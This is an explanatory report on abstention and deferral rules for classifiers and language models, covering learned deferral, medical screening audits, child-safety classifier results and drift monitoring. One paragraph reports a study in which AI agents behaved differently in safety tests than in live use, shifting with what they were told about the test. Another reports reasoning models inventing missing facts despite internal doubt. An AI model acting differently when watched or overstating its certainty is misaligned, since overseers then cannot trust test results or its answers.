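Engineers who prefer hand-set rules like being able to read them. A bank can write "book any cheque that scores 0.80 or more" in a procedure, show it to a regulator and explain it to a customer whose cheque was delayed. It can also replay last year's cheques at any other threshold and count the errors. A method such as Learn then Test can certify the rule because the rule doesn't change between testing and use.

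Staff can also change a hand-set threshold in minutes, but retraining takes longer. Anthropic spent several weeks rewriting the rules for its biology classifier and retraining it.

These advantages apply to the threshold but not to the score that is compared with it. Mia's preset cut-off of 0.1117 was easy to read, but at that setting the program would have recalled nearly half of the women screened in Aberdeen.

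### The case for learned rules

A confidence threshold depends only on how likely the program is to be wrong, but passing a case to a person helps only if the person is more likely to be right. Suppose the cheque program has a 70% chance of reading each of two cheques correctly. The clerk has a 95% chance with the first, which is in joined-up handwriting, but only a 60% chance with the second, which has water damage. A threshold of 0.80 sends both to the clerk, although the program is more likely to read the damaged one correctly.

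To treat the two cheques differently, the rule needs an estimate of the clerk's accuracy on each, which it can learn from the clerk's past readings. A learned rule can also use context that a list of blocked words ignores, such as whether a question about a drug comes with details of a patient's treatment.

### SelectiveNet trains the selector with the classifier

Geifman and El-Yaniv (2019), in *SelectiveNet*, trained a single network to predict and abstain. A shared body processes the input and feeds three output layers, called heads:

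- the prediction head gives the answer;
- the selection head gives a number between 0 and 1, and the network answers only if it is above 0.5;
- the auxiliary head also predicts the answer, but only during training.

The designers choose a target coverage, and training minimizes

average error on accepted cases + 32 × (shortfall in coverage)².

The average weights each case by its selection value, so the network can reduce its loss by giving difficult cases low values. The penalty stops it from rejecting nearly everything. If the target is 80% and the network accepts 70%, the penalty is 32 × 0.1² = 0.32. The auxiliary head adds an ordinary loss on all cases, with equal weight. Without it, the network would concentrate on an easy subset before it had learned useful features.

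On CIFAR-10, the collection of small photographs in ten categories, SelectiveNet made fewer errors than an ordinary network with a threshold on MaxProb, its highest class probability:

| Coverage | Error rate with a MaxProb threshold | Error rate with SelectiveNet |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 4.55% | 4.16% |
| 90% | 2.89% | 2.43% |
| 80% | 1.05% | 0.86% |
| 70% | 0.42% | 0.32% |

A network trained to accept 70% of photographs (70% coverage) accepted 77% of the test photographs. Geifman and El-Yaniv corrected this by using a separate set of unlabelled photographs to choose a new cut-off for the network's selection value. By their formula, 5,000 photographs are enough to bring coverage within about two percentage points of the target with 95% probability, if future photographs come from the same source. The learned rule therefore still uses a fixed threshold that, like any other, depends on old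 data.

The improvement may have come from how the classifier was trained. *Towards Better Selective Classification* (Feng et al., 2022) examined methods that add a separate selection head, as SelectiveNet does, or an extra output for abstaining. Its results suggest that these methods do well because their training produces a classifier that generalizes better to new data, not because of how they select cases.

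Other comparisons give little reason to prefer a separate selector. On one dataset in *Deep Neural Network Benchmarks for Selective Classification* (2024), many learned methods and plain thresholds performed about equally well. *Selective classification under distribution shifts* finds that common confidence scores are sensitive to the overall scale of a network's raw outputs, and proposes replacing them with two scores that are calculated from the raw outputs and need no retraining. An engineer whose threshold works badly could try a better score before training a new selector.

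### Learning to defer counts the expert's mistakes

SelectiveNet does not account for what happens after it abstains. *Predict Responsibly* (Madras et al., 2017) introduced *learning to defer*, which includes the expert's decisions in the loss that the system is trained to minimize. If the system answers, the loss is 1 when the answer is wrong and 0 when it is right. If it defers, the loss is 1 when the expert is wrong and 0 when the expert is right, plus any penalty for using the expert's time.

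This cost jumps between 0 and 1, so training methods that improve a network in small steps cannot minimize it directly. Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, replace it with a smooth loss. They treat "defer" as one more possible output, and the network divides a total probability of 1 among the ordinary answers and deferring. In its simplest form, the loss for each training case is

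−log(probability of the right answer) − *e* × log(probability of deferring),

where *e* is 1 if the expert was right on that case and 0 otherwise. The first part is the usual loss for training a classifier. The second part encourages the network to defer on cases like those the expert got right.

Mozannar and Sontag prove that this loss is *consistent*. With enough data and a sufficiently flexible network, minimizing it leads to the rule that makes the fewest errors for the program and the expert together. In that ideal case, each output is proportional to the chance that the corresponding choice is right:

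| | Program's likeliest reading | Other reading | Clerk | Share for the likeliest reading | Share for deferring | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joined-up handwriting | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0.95 | 0.70/1.95 = 36% | 0.95/1.95 = 49% | Defer |
| Water damage | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.70/1.60 = 44% | 0.60/1.60 = 38% | Answer |

Real networks have limited flexibility, and *Mastering Multiple-Expert Routing* (2025) points out that several loss functions derived from this one lack the stronger guarantee that training will find a perfect rule if the network can represent one. Learning to defer also needs records of the expert's decisions on cases with known answers, so a bank that has never recorded its clerks' mistakes has no data to train the system on.

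### CoDoC's rule for deferring to doctors

Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues (2022), in *Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis*, applied the idea to medical images. Hospitals often cannot modify a diagnostic program, for regulatory or commercial reasons. The researchers, most of them at Google and DeepMind, therefore built CoDoC as a separate small model that receives only the diagnostic program's score. They built the rule in four steps:

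1. Collect past cases, each with the program's score, the clinician's opinion and the true diagnosis.
2. Estimate how often the program and the clinician are right at each score, for patients with and without the disease. Smooth the estimates, because few patients have exactly the same score.
3. Calculate the advantage of deferring at each score, using a weight that people choose to balance missed disease against false alarms.
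4. Defer wherever the advantage is positive.

CoDoC uses data to set the range of scores for which a case goes to a clinician. A person can read the limits of that range and write them down, so CoDoC keeps much of the transparency of a hand-set rule.

The researchers tested CoDoC on mammograms from 25,856 women at two English screening centres. Doctors had found cancer in 414 of the women within 39 months. In ordinary practice, two people read each mammogram, and a third may settle disagreements.

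| | Cancers flagged (sensitivity) | Women without cancer cleared (specificity) |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic program alone | 64.9% | 93.9% |
| Two readers, with a third if needed | 67.6% | 96.1% |
| CoDoC, deferring to those readers | 68.3% | 96.9% |

CoDoC would have cut the average number of human readings from 2.1 to 0.7 per woman, and recalls from 48 to 41 per 1,000 women. The paper's summary reports 25% fewer false positives, but the specificity figures in the table imply about 20% fewer.

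In a New York dataset, with a program from different developers, CoDoC raised specificity from the radiologists' 84.5% to 90.9%, while sensitivity stayed at 96.7%. The test set contained only about 30 patients with cancer, so the sensitivity figure is uncertain.

CoDoC helped less with chest X-rays from tuberculosis screening in Bangladesh. It improved specificity by 1.7 to 5.0 percentage points for three of five commercial programs, compared with using each program alone. The other two programs were already much better than the radiologists. To check whether a more flexible rule could have helped with these two, the researchers trained one on the test cases and allowed it up to ten score ranges. Even with that advantage, it barely improved on the programs alone, so no rule based only on their scores would have been worth using.

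Dvijotham and colleagues also compared CoDoC with a simpler method, which searches past cases for the cut-offs that would have worked best. The two methods gave nearly identical results with plenty of past cases, but CoDoC did better with fewer than 1,000, because many cut-offs can look equally good on a small sample and smoothing helps to choose among them.

These results come from old records, and no patient's care depended on CoDoC. Google DeepMind (2023) described the medical setting as hypothetical. The clinicians had made their decisions during ordinary work, and doctors might become more careful or more tired if they saw only the cases that a program had found difficult.

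### Why tests teach language models to guess

The rewards a language model receives in training teach it when to abstain, and developers often choose training methods that improve its test results. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) argues that most tests reward guessing. If a right answer earns one point and both a wrong answer and "I don't know" earn none, even a guess with a 1% chance of being right has a higher expected score than abstaining. Of the ten popular tests the paper examined, nine gave no credit for abstaining. The tenth gave partial credit, but its grading could still rank "I don't know" below an answer with invented facts.

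They propose stating a confidence threshold *t* in the instructions for each question. A right answer earns one point, "I don't know" earns zero, and a wrong answer loses *t*/(1 − *t*) points. For a model with probability *p* of being right, answering has an expected score of

*p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*),

which is positive only if *p* is greater than *t*. At a threshold of 0.75, a wrong answer loses three points (the paper prints two, but its formula gives three). A model that is 80% sure then expects 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 points from answering, while one that is 70% sure expects to lose 0.2 points. This is Chow's rule written as an exam score.

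The argument explains the incentives well. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* adds that false answers are not inevitable, because a model can abstain when it is uncertain. But changing the scoring will help only if models can learn to judge their own chance of being right and act on it.

### AbstentionBench and reasoning models

*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 language models on 20 datasets, with more than 35,000 questions that have no definite answer. One question asks how much of a drug to give a dog and states the prescribed dose per kilogram, but not the dog's weight. Others rest on a false premise or ask about something nobody knows.

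Larger models were hardly better at abstaining than smaller ones. Models with extra training in step-by-step reasoning abstained 24% less often, on average, than the models they were built from, even on mathematics and science questions. They often invented the missing information, and sometimes expressed doubt while reasoning but still gave a definite answer. In a series of models released at successive stages of training, the stage that rewarded verifiably correct answers made abstention worse. This fits Kalai and colleagues' argument, because such a reward gives no credit for abstaining.

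*Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) found that reasoning models have internal information about whether a problem can be solved but do not use it to abstain. If so, better training could help, since the models already have much of the information they need.

The models tested in AbstentionBench, such as GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, are now old. Limited evidence suggests that the problem continued in newer models into 2026. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026) summarizes results from the new version of Kalai and colleagues' paper, published in *Nature* in 2026. According to this summary, four leading models abstained more when the stated threshold rose, but at thresholds of 0.75 and 0.9, all four would have scored higher by never answering.

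Live in the Future, a weaker source, gives figures for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 from a knowledge test by the company Artificial Analysis. The model, released in April 2026, got 57% of the questions right, a record for that test. On the rest, it gave a wrong answer instead of abstaining nearly nine times in ten. This implies it answered about 95% of all the questions and got about 40% of those wrong. Companies have since released stronger models, which may abstain more reliably.

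### Training a model to follow a stated threshold

Moon tested whether 12 versions of small open models, with 3 to 8 billion parameters, follow a threshold stated in the prompt when answering short factual questions. At a threshold of 0.75, the models abstained on 20% of questions. Adding the line "Reply with only your answer, or with 'I abstain'" raised this to 91%. But with that line in place, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 changed the abstention rate by less than one percentage point.

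Moon then trained one of the models, OLMo 3 7B, on examples that showed when to answer at thresholds of 0.5 and 0.9, but the model did not learn a general rule. At a threshold of 0.3, which was not in the examples, it answered 17% of questions, fewer than the 31% it answered at the stricter threshold of 0.5. At 0.75 it answered 1%, but that figure rose to at least 93% when Moon added "Keep your reply to a few words" before the question.

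Training at four thresholds instead of two worked better. The model now answered less often as the threshold rose, with 64% coverage at 0.3, 27% at 0.5 and 5% at 0.75. The request for brevity still brought coverage back to 93%.

For comparison, Moon applied a threshold outside the model. The system prompted the model to judge whether its answer was correct, converted the reply into a calibrated probability, and released the answer only if that probability exceeded the threshold. Raising the threshold can therefore never increase the number of questions answered. At a threshold of 0.75, this system scored slightly better than the trained model, which did about as well as a system that never answered.

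Other results favour learning more. The same training on a different model, Qwen2.5-7B, gave a clear gain at 0.75, although Moon tried it only once. Moon also cites a 2025 study by Mohamadi and others, in which separate models trained for particular penalties beat an external threshold when the penalties were high. A single model that was told which penalty applied responded only weakly to it. A company with one fixed use for its model may therefore succeed with trained abstention where a general-purpose developer does not.

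### Does learning cure distribution shift?

A learned rule is as fixed as a hand-set threshold until someone retrains it, though supporters sometimes hope it will adapt when the data change. In Moon's experiment, a very small shift, a request for brevity, removed nearly all of the model's learned abstention.

Moon's external threshold also failed when the data changed. After calibration on one set of trivia questions, it answered 29% of the questions in another set at a threshold of 0.75, and made so many errors that never answering would have scored higher. When the two sets were swapped, it was too cautious but did not score worse than never answering. So neither kind of rule is reliably safer when the data changes. Raising the external threshold still never increased coverage, which is the only thing that rule guarantees.

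Dvijotham and colleagues tested CoDoC on mammograms from a US screening centre that the diagnostic program had not been trained on, after retraining CoDoC's deferral rule on cases from that centre. The program's accuracy fell there, but CoDoC still outperformed both the program and the radiologists, raising sensitivity by 6.9 percentage points over the radiologists at one setting. They report some improvement with as few as 40 local cases, which is encouraging for hospitals that can collect them. Because they retrained the rule, the test does not show how the old one would have performed unchanged, though the results are sometimes read as evidence that learned deferral still works after a move to a new hospital.

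The people who receive the cases can change too. Suppose the clerk who reads joined-up handwriting correctly 95% of the time retires, and the replacement is right only 65% of the time. The program is right 70% of the time, so it is now the better reader. A rule trained on the old clerk's decisions still defers, so the error rate on these cheques rises from 5% to 35%, when the program alone would have misread 30%. The cheques and the program haven't changed, so monitoring the program's inputs and scores would not reveal the problem. A plain confidence threshold would also send these cheques to the new clerk, but a bank that paid for a learned rule may wrongly assume that it accounts for the new clerk's ability.

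How much this matters depends on how different the new people are. In the English data, CoDoC improved sensitivity, specificity or both for every reader whose decisions it had not learned from. Those readers had similar training to the ones it had learned from and worked in the same screening programme, so the test gives little evidence of how CoDoC would perform in a hospital that replaces specialists with trainees. Researchers are working on systems that keep learning while the available experts change, as in *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* (2026). Such a system could detect the new clerk's errors, but only if someone records the true amounts, and its rule would no longer be the one the bank had tested.

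### Firm rules and judgement at Anthropic and OpenAI

AI companies make a similar choice when they write the policies that shape a model's trained refusals. Anthropic trains its Claude models using a constitution that describes how they should behave. The version it published in January 2026, in *Claude's new constitution*, replaced a list of separate principles with explanations of why Claude should act in certain ways, but kept firm rules for some especially high-stakes cases. When aims conflict, Claude should generally give priority to safety, which here means not undermining appropriate human oversight. Anthropic's reason is that training may leave current models with mistaken beliefs, flawed values or poor judgement, and people need to be able to correct the models.

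OpenAI moved in the same direction in October 2026 with *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. The update organized OpenAI's guidance around five values, beginning with faithfulness to human intent, and retired much of the detailed guidance on style. OpenAI reasons that more capable models need judgement in situations their instructions don't cover. Models are to use that judgement within firm boundaries that OpenAI sets, and subject to human oversight.

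Both companies thus reserve fixed rules for a limited set of cases and leave most refusals to learned judgement. Even the fixed rules in these documents are not programmed cut-offs, so the model has to learn to follow them. As with any trained refusal, only testing can establish how reliably it does.

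## How is an abstention rule audited?

An audit checks whether an abstention rule still does what it was meant to do. Auditors review the records of how the threshold was set, test the rule and its fallback before launch, and check live cases for as long as the system runs.

### Where the number came from

For the bank's cheque program, a useful record might look like this:

| Item | Invented entry |
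|---|---|
| Threshold and score | 0.80 on the highest class probability |
| Software versions | Cheque reader 3.2, scanner software 7.1 |
| Tuning data | 5,000 cheques from city branches, March |
| Reason for the number | Error target of 1%, with a 5% permitted chance of failure |
| Fallback | Clerks, up to 800 cheques a day |
| Approval | Name of the responsible manager, date |

An auditor can use the tuning data to recalculate the threshold. If the result is not 0.80, someone has changed the number or copied it from another product. The auditor then compares each entry with the current system. New scanner software is a reason to test again even if the cheque reader is the same, because the cut-off in the Aberdeen breast-screening study stopped working as intended after an upgrade of X-ray machines. If the bank refuses to share its model, a cryptographic proof like the one in *Confidential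 Guardian* can show that the outputs came from the model the bank committed to.

### Eight eye-screening programs on the same patients

The next step is to test the rule on local cases. *Automated retinal image analysis systems to triage for grading of diabetic retinopathy* (Rudnicka, Shakespeare and colleagues, 2025) reports such a test for a screening service in north-east London. Eight of the 25 invited vendors took part. The researchers ran the eight programs on a secure server, using photographs from 201,438 screening visits in 2021 and 2022. No vendor had trained its program on these photographs or could see the human grades.

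Each program either clears a visit or passes it to a human grader, because it has found signs of disease or cannot assess the photographs. Passing a visit on is the abstention. The table compares the programs with the final human grade:

| Program | All visits passed on | Visits with disease needing referral: passed on | Visits without such disease: passed on | Visits with the most severe grade: passed on |
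|---|---|---|---|---|
| MONA | 22.8% | 84.2% | 13.5% | 96.8% |
| Remidio | 28.3% | 87.0% | 19.1% | 97.1% |
| Retmarker | 32.7% | 83.7% | 24.6% | 97.7% |
| OphtAI | 34.1% | 89.8% | 25.5% | 95.8% |
| EyeArt | 48.5% | 98.2% | 39.8% | 99.4% |
| DRISTi | 49.8% | 87.2% | 44.0% | 98.7% |
| Eyecheckup | 64.9% | 95.8% | 60.1% | 97.5% |
| NEC | 73.5% | 98.7% | 69.5% | 99.5% |

Remidio and DRISTi caught almost the same share of the disease that needs referral, but DRISTi sent on more than twice as many of the other visits. Its score therefore ranks these patients worse at that level of detection, and changing the threshold would not close the gap. MONA and EyeArt are harder to compare, because EyeArt caught more disease but also sent on more healthy patients. An auditor would need results at several thresholds to find out which of them ranks patients better. Six of the eight programs had a second approved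 threshold, meant for more severe disease, so an audit report has to state which one the auditors used.

The results also depend on how auditors count unreadable photographs. The study's figures imply that human graders finally classed about 5,600 visits as ungradable. EyeArt sent about 96% of these visits to human graders, while MONA sent only about 36% and cleared the rest. If auditors count all of them as visits the program should have sent, MONA's detection rate falls from 84.2% to 75.2%. England requires human graders to detect more than 85% of disease that needs referral. Two of the eight programs miss that standard when auditors exclude the ungradable visits, and five miss it when auditors include them.

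### Results by group

Rudnicka and colleagues chose such a large sample because the most severe grade is rare and they wanted precise detection rates for each of the area's three main ethnic groups. That grade appeared in fewer than 2,000 visits, about 1% of the total. For moderate to severe disease, each program's detection rate typically varied by less than two percentage points between groups, though the differences were larger among older patients.

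False refusals varied more, and the group with the higher rate differed between products. Among patients without disease that needed referral, DRISTi falsely refused 54.4% of white patients' visits and 37.8% of Black patients' visits, while EyeArt falsely refused 35.8% and 48.1%. A clinic therefore cannot assume that one product's audit by group applies to another. Detection also varied by age. MONA caught 90.2% of referable disease in patients under 30 but 76.2% in those aged 75 or over. Cataracts and small pupils probably explain part of that difference.

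The human grades are an imperfect standard. A second grader checked only 10% of the visits that the first grader had found free of disease, and earlier research found that graders miss 2–4% of referable cases, so some of the programs' apparent false alarms may be correct. The 17 vendors that did not take part may also have expected worse results. Even so, the study is more useful to buyers than an earlier American comparison of seven programs, described by Retinal Physician, a journal for eye specialists. That comparison found detection rates from 51% to 86%, but the publication withheld the products' names.

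### Rehearsing a change

Auditors can test some of the changes they expect in advance. The bank could put 500 old cheques through a new scanner and compare each new score with the old one. Because the cheques are the same, any difference comes from the scanner. If 40 cheques fell below the threshold and five rose above it, the clerk would get 35 more cheques per 500, and the auditor would check whether the program had misread any of the five. To test a change in prevalence, the auditor can give the rarer cases more weight in the existing sample and recalculate the error rates.

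A new version of the model needs the same audit. In a study published in 2025, British researchers compared two versions of Lunit Insight MMG, a commercial program that reads mammograms. They used PERFORMS, a scheme that tests the National Health Service's mammogram readers every year on difficult cases with known outcomes. Both versions read 600 cases, and the researchers compared them with more than 1,200 human readers who had taken the same tests between 2012 and 2023.

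| | Old version | New version | Human readers |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.93 | 0.94 | – |
| Cancers flagged (sensitivity) | – | 88.7% | 83.2% |
| Women without cancer cleared (specificity) | 87.4% | 88.2% | 79.0% |

The two versions did not differ significantly. A hospital can get such a result soon after an update, whereas in live screening it may take years to learn which cleared women had cancer. But 600 cases are too few to rule out a small decline, especially for a rare type of tumour. The test sets also contain far more cancers than ordinary screening does, which may have led the human readers to recall more women than usual. Because every hospital takes the same test, the test would not reveal a problem with one hospital's X-ray machines.

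A single summary figure can mislead auditors when they compare versions. Rabanser and Papernot note that the area under the accuracy–coverage curve favours a model that is more accurate without abstaining, even if the score it uses to decide when to abstain is no better at picking out errors. Comparing the versions at the coverage the site will use is safer.

### Testing the fallback under load

Auditors should test the fallback under heavy load. Waymo's remote staff, for example, coped with dark traffic signals until a large blackout. In a load test, the operator sends reviewers a surge of cases and records how long each case waits, what the system does in the meantime, and whether anyone notices the backlog. The test should also include the loss of a phone or network connection.

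The audit must test reviewers' accuracy as well as their speed, because people may make more mistakes when they hurry. The auditor can mix cases with known answers into the queue without telling the reviewers which they are. Suppose that the bank's clerks misread 3% of these cheques on a normal day and 12% during a surge. If each review costs £1 and each error costs £50, sending a cheque to a clerk costs an average of £1 + 0.03 × £50 = £2.50 on a normal day and £1 + 0.12 × £50 = £7 during a surge. By Chow's rule, the right threshold is 0.95 on a normal day and 0.86 during the surge. If the bank kept its threshold at 0.95 during the surge, it would send clerks some cheques that would cost less, on average, to leave to the program.

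### OpenAI's child-safety classifier, offline and live

A system that passes every test before launch can still perform differently in use. In November 2026, OpenAI released a classifier that flags possible child sexual abuse material in images for human review. The accompanying model card (OpenAI, 2026) explains how the company selected the launch version and reports offline tests, live tests and results by demographic group. Rodriguez, Matias and colleagues (2026) write in *OpenAI's Model Card is a Great Step Forward for Child Safety* that other developers of such classifiers do not publish model cards. Outsiders can hardly run their own tests, because possessing the images is a crime in most countries. OpenAI worked with the US National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, which gave it controlled access to data from past cases.

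Abusive images, like harmful chatbot requests, are rare in live use, so *precision*, the share of flags that are correct, is much lower in live use than in an offline test. If a classifier flags 90% of abusive images and 0.1% of harmless ones, its precision is 99.9% when half of the images are abusive and about 8% when one in 10,000 is. A platform that used the offline figure to plan its review team would have far too few reviewers.

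OpenAI also compared the new classifier with its existing tool on images that users had uploaded. It estimated that the new one would flag 48% fewer images and find about as many abusive ones, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Releases Free CSAM Detection Tool and ChatGPT Warnings* (2026). Precision would therefore rise by a factor of about 1.9 (1/0.52), which matches the company's statement that flags were about twice as likely to be right. But the comparison does not show how many abusive images both tools missed, because finding those would require people to check images that neither tool had flagged.

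Three companies that tried the classifier early reported results that measure different things. At fal, reviewers confirmed that 72% of high-confidence flags were previously unknown abuse material, which is a measure of precision. At invideo AI, one flagged case in four led to a ban, a rate that also depends on the company's ban rules. SafetyKit found that the classifier detected 90% of cases involving sexualized drawings or animations of children, which is a detection rate for that category alone.

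The most serious problem was a gap between racial groups. The main signal flagged about 61% of the abusive images tagged as showing Black children, compared with 84.5–90.3% for the other racial groups. Rodriguez and colleagues credit OpenAI with disclosing the gap and say it should investigate the causes. An auditor could start with the scores of the missed images. If most are just below the threshold, lowering it would catch them but cause more false alarms. If they are far below it, OpenAI would have to improve the model.

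For the fallback, OpenAI also requires that any organization wanting the classifier be able to review flagged images and report them to the National Center, according to ROOST's *More Ways to Protect Children with Coop and a Milestone for Transparency* (2026).

Testing a language model can change its behaviour. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, studied how AI agents respond to warnings, restrictions and obstacles during long tasks. All six models did worse in safety tests than in comparable live situations. Telling an agent that it was being tested made no significant difference, but telling it what the test was for improved its results substantially, and giving it a false purpose made them worse. These tests made the agents look less safe than they were in use, but an auditor cannot assume that other tests will err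 in the same direction, so an audit has to include live cases.

### Reviewing accepted and refused cases

Live review needs a random sample of the cases the system accepted and another of the cases it refused. To judge a refusal, the auditor needs to know what the system would have answered, so the system must store that answer even when it abstains. The reviewer should decide before seeing the stored answer, since people tend to agree with suggestions they are shown.

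Retinal Physician describes an example from English eye screening. An evaluation of 20,258 screening visits supported replacing the first human grader with a program, as long as people graded every visit the program did not clear and a random 10% of those it cleared.

In north-east London, MONA cleared 155,578 visits, of which about 3,870 (2.5%) had disease that needed referral. Human graders who checked a random 10% of the cleared visits would find about 387 of these misses, enough to estimate the miss rate to within about a quarter of a percentage point. But 97% of the misses were of the mildest grade that needs referral. Only about 63 were of the most severe grade, and the sample would contain about six of them. Most of the patients with missed disease would not be in the sample. To find more of them, a clinic can also have people check cleared visits with scores close to the threshold,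 as long as it leaves the results of these extra checks out of the estimate.

### The abstention rate as an alarm

The abstention rate is the easiest thing to monitor because measuring it doesn't require knowing the correct answers. The company in the earlier example refers 8% of its 10,000 daily requests for review, or about 800. Chance alone typically moves that count by about 27, so a jump to 900 is a clear sign that something has changed. In Aberdeen, monitoring monthly recall rates would have revealed the effect of the software upgrades.

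The alarm does not detect wrong answers that score above the threshold. If the error rate among the 9,200 accepted requests rises from 1% to 3%, the system makes 276 mistakes a day instead of 92 but still refers the same 800 requests. The total number of referrals can also stay level when the system refers more requests from one group and fewer from another, so the company should track each group separately.

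Detecting confident errors requires the right answers for accepted cases, which many organizations never obtain. A bank hears about a misread cheque only if a customer complains. A patient whom a program clears usually has no further tests, and a disease it missed may be discovered years later or in another hospital.

### Fifty cheques a day

Suppose that the bank has a clerk review 50 randomly chosen accepted cheques every day for ten days. If the error rate is 1%, the clerk should find about five errors among the 500 cheques, and if it has risen to 3%, about 15. The bank decides to investigate if the clerk finds 11 or more. The Poisson distribution, a standard approximation for counts of rare events, gives the chance of an alarm:

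| True error rate | Expected errors in 500 cheques | Chance of an alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5 | 1.4% |
| 2% | 10 | 42% |
| 3% | 15 | 88% |
| 5% | 25 | 99.9% |

The check usually detects a threefold rise in the error rate but often misses a doubling. The alarm level is also a hand-set threshold. If the bank lowers it from 11 errors to nine, the check catches the rise to 3% about 96% of the time, but false alarms become five times as common, at 6.8%.

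These figures hold only if the clerk notices every error. If the clerk overlooks one in five, a true rate of 3% looks like 2.4%, and the chance of an alarm drops from 88% to 65%. The sample may also be too small to audit the rule for a minority of customers. If one accepted cheque in ten comes from group B, the clerk reviews only 50 of that group's cheques in ten days and, at an error rate of 3%, would expect one or two errors. The bank would need a separate, larger sample of group B's cheques.

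### Checking every day without more false alarms

The test has a 1.4% chance of a false alarm each time the bank runs it. Over 36 ten-day periods, about a year, the chance of at least one false alarm is roughly 40%. The chance is higher if the manager also checks the running count every morning and acts whenever it seems high.

*Sequential tests* allow someone to check the results after every case. A simple one for the bank works like this:

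1. Start an evidence total at 1.
2. For each misread cheque, multiply the total by 3, because an error is three times as likely at a 3% error rate as at 1%.
3. For each correct reading, multiply it by 0.97/0.99, or about 0.98.
4. Raise the alarm if the total ever reaches 100.

At an error rate of 1%, the average multiplier is 0.01 × 3 + 0.99 × (0.97/0.99) = 1, so the total does not grow on average. By Ville's inequality, a result from 1939, such a total has at most a 1 in 100 chance of ever reaching 100, however long the bank continues and however often it looks. If the error rate is 3% from the start, the total reaches 100 after about 380 cheques on average, or between seven and eight days. A severe fault can show up on the first day, since five errors among the first 40 cheques bring the total to about 119.

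This test is slower to detect a rise in errors after a long period at an acceptable error rate, because the total shrinks during that period. After 1,000 cheques at a 1% error rate, the total is typically about 0.0001, and a rise to 3% would then take about three weeks to detect instead of eight days. Jaehyeok Shin, Aaditya Ramdas and Alessandro Rinaldo developed *e-detectors* for this situation. In one version, the bank starts a new total every day and adds up all the totals. If the alarm sounds when the sum reaches 1,000, false alarms will be at least 1,000 days apart on average. This version detects a rise faster, but the bank loses the lifetime limit on false alarms.

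*Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts* (Podkopaev and Ramdas, 2022) describes a test for deployed models. Before launch, engineers use labelled cases to calculate an upper limit for the model's normal error rate. During use, they calculate a lower limit for the current error rate that remains valid at every moment. The test raises an alarm when the lower limit exceeds the upper one by more than a chosen tolerance. A change in the data that leaves the error rate alone should not trigger it, and the paper's experiments on simulated and real data cover both harmless and harmful changes. Labels may arrive late or for only some cases, but the labelled cases must represent the rest. For example, if a bank learned only of errors that customers complained about, the guarantee would not hold.

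*WATCH* (2025), by Drew Prinster, Xing Han, Anqi Liu and Suchi Saria, also tries to identify what has changed. It ranks each new labelled case by how unusual it is compared with earlier ones. If nothing has changed, every rank is equally likely, so a running total of evidence grows when too many cases land at one end. WATCH also reweights the earlier cases to match a moderate change in the mix of inputs, so the bank could start to receive more handwritten cheques without an alarm, as long as the program read them as well as before. An alarm means that the relationship between inputs and right answers has changed, or that the inputs are too unlike the old ones for reweighting to work. The method did better than existing ones on real datasets, but it depends on estimating the new mix of inputs well, and it still needs right answers.

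*Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels* (2024) replaces the right answers with the predictions of a second model, trained to estimate when the first one is wrong. In experiments, the method detected several kinds of harmful change and kept false alarms under control. It would suit a hospital that waits years for the right answers, but the second model can also fail when the data change, as a similar one did in Doku's experiment with film ratings. The hospital would still need answers from people for a small random sample of cleared patients to check the monitor.

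## How is a threshold re-tuned, and who must approve the change?

After an alarm, engineers have to find out what has changed before they move the threshold. The methods open to them depend on what they know about the new cases:

| What the engineers have | Method | What it assumes | How it goes wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| New cases with right answers | A new threshold for each site or software version | The labelled cases represent the rest | Labels arrive late or are scarce |
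| New scores only | Align the new scores with the old ones | Prevalence and ranking have not changed | It hides a real rise in disease |
| New scores only | Correct for a new prevalence | Ill and healthy patients look the same as before | It mistakes a new scanner for an outbreak |
| The outcome of each case, soon afterwards | Adaptive conformal inference | The outcomes are complete and true | Missing or false reports push the threshold the wrong way |
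| New cases without answers | Refuse wherever plausible models disagree | The right answer to a given input has not changed | The system may refuse nearly everything |

### New thresholds from fresh labels

The most dependable way to re-tune a threshold is to collect new cases with known answers and repeat the original tuning, for example with Learn then Test. Each site or software version gets its own threshold, as in Aberdeen, where Mia's vendor supplied two cut-offs.

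Collecting labels can take a long time. About 0.8% of the Aberdeen screens detected cancer, so a similar hospital would need about 12,400 screens to find 100 cancers. Even then, a measured sensitivity of 90% would be uncertain by about six percentage points either way. Until the hospital has enough cases, it must keep a threshold it no longer trusts or have people read every scan.

The labels also have to cover both sides of the old threshold. The bank's clerk reads only the cheques that score below 0.80. Those readings can show whether the bank can safely lower the threshold, but to learn whether to raise it, the bank needs correct readings for a sample of the cheques booked without the clerk.

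Small samples can produce bad thresholds even with a careful method. Saeed and colleagues retrained two language models on new tasks and then certified a new threshold for each task on 160 cases, with a target error rate of 10%. On its original tasks, the smaller model had an error rate of 11.6%. On financial news from Twitter, it answered only five of 400 questions and got two of them wrong. The researchers call certifying a threshold on so few cases fragile.

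### Aligning new scores with old ones

If a new scanner shifts the scores but leaves their order intact, engineers can repair the threshold without any right answers. Roschewitz, Khara and colleagues (2023), in *Automatic correction of performance drift under acquisition shift in medical image classification*, describe a method with three steps:

1. Record how the scores were distributed on the old scanner, and how they are distributed on the new one.
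2. Match the two distributions. A score higher than 60% of the new scores becomes the score that was higher than 60% of the old ones.
3. Convert every later score in the same way and keep the old threshold.

The researchers trained a network on 12,285 mammography cases and chose a threshold on 3,221 British cases from a Hologic machine, at the point where sensitivity equalled specificity. They then applied it to images from three other manufacturers' machines. In each of 500 repetitions, they used 1,000 cases to fit the alignment and 2,500 others to test it. The table gives Youden's index, which is sensitivity plus specificity minus 1:

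| Machine | Country | Before alignment | After alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMS Giotto | Hungary | 0.295 | 0.651 |
| Siemens | UK | 0.599 | 0.594 |
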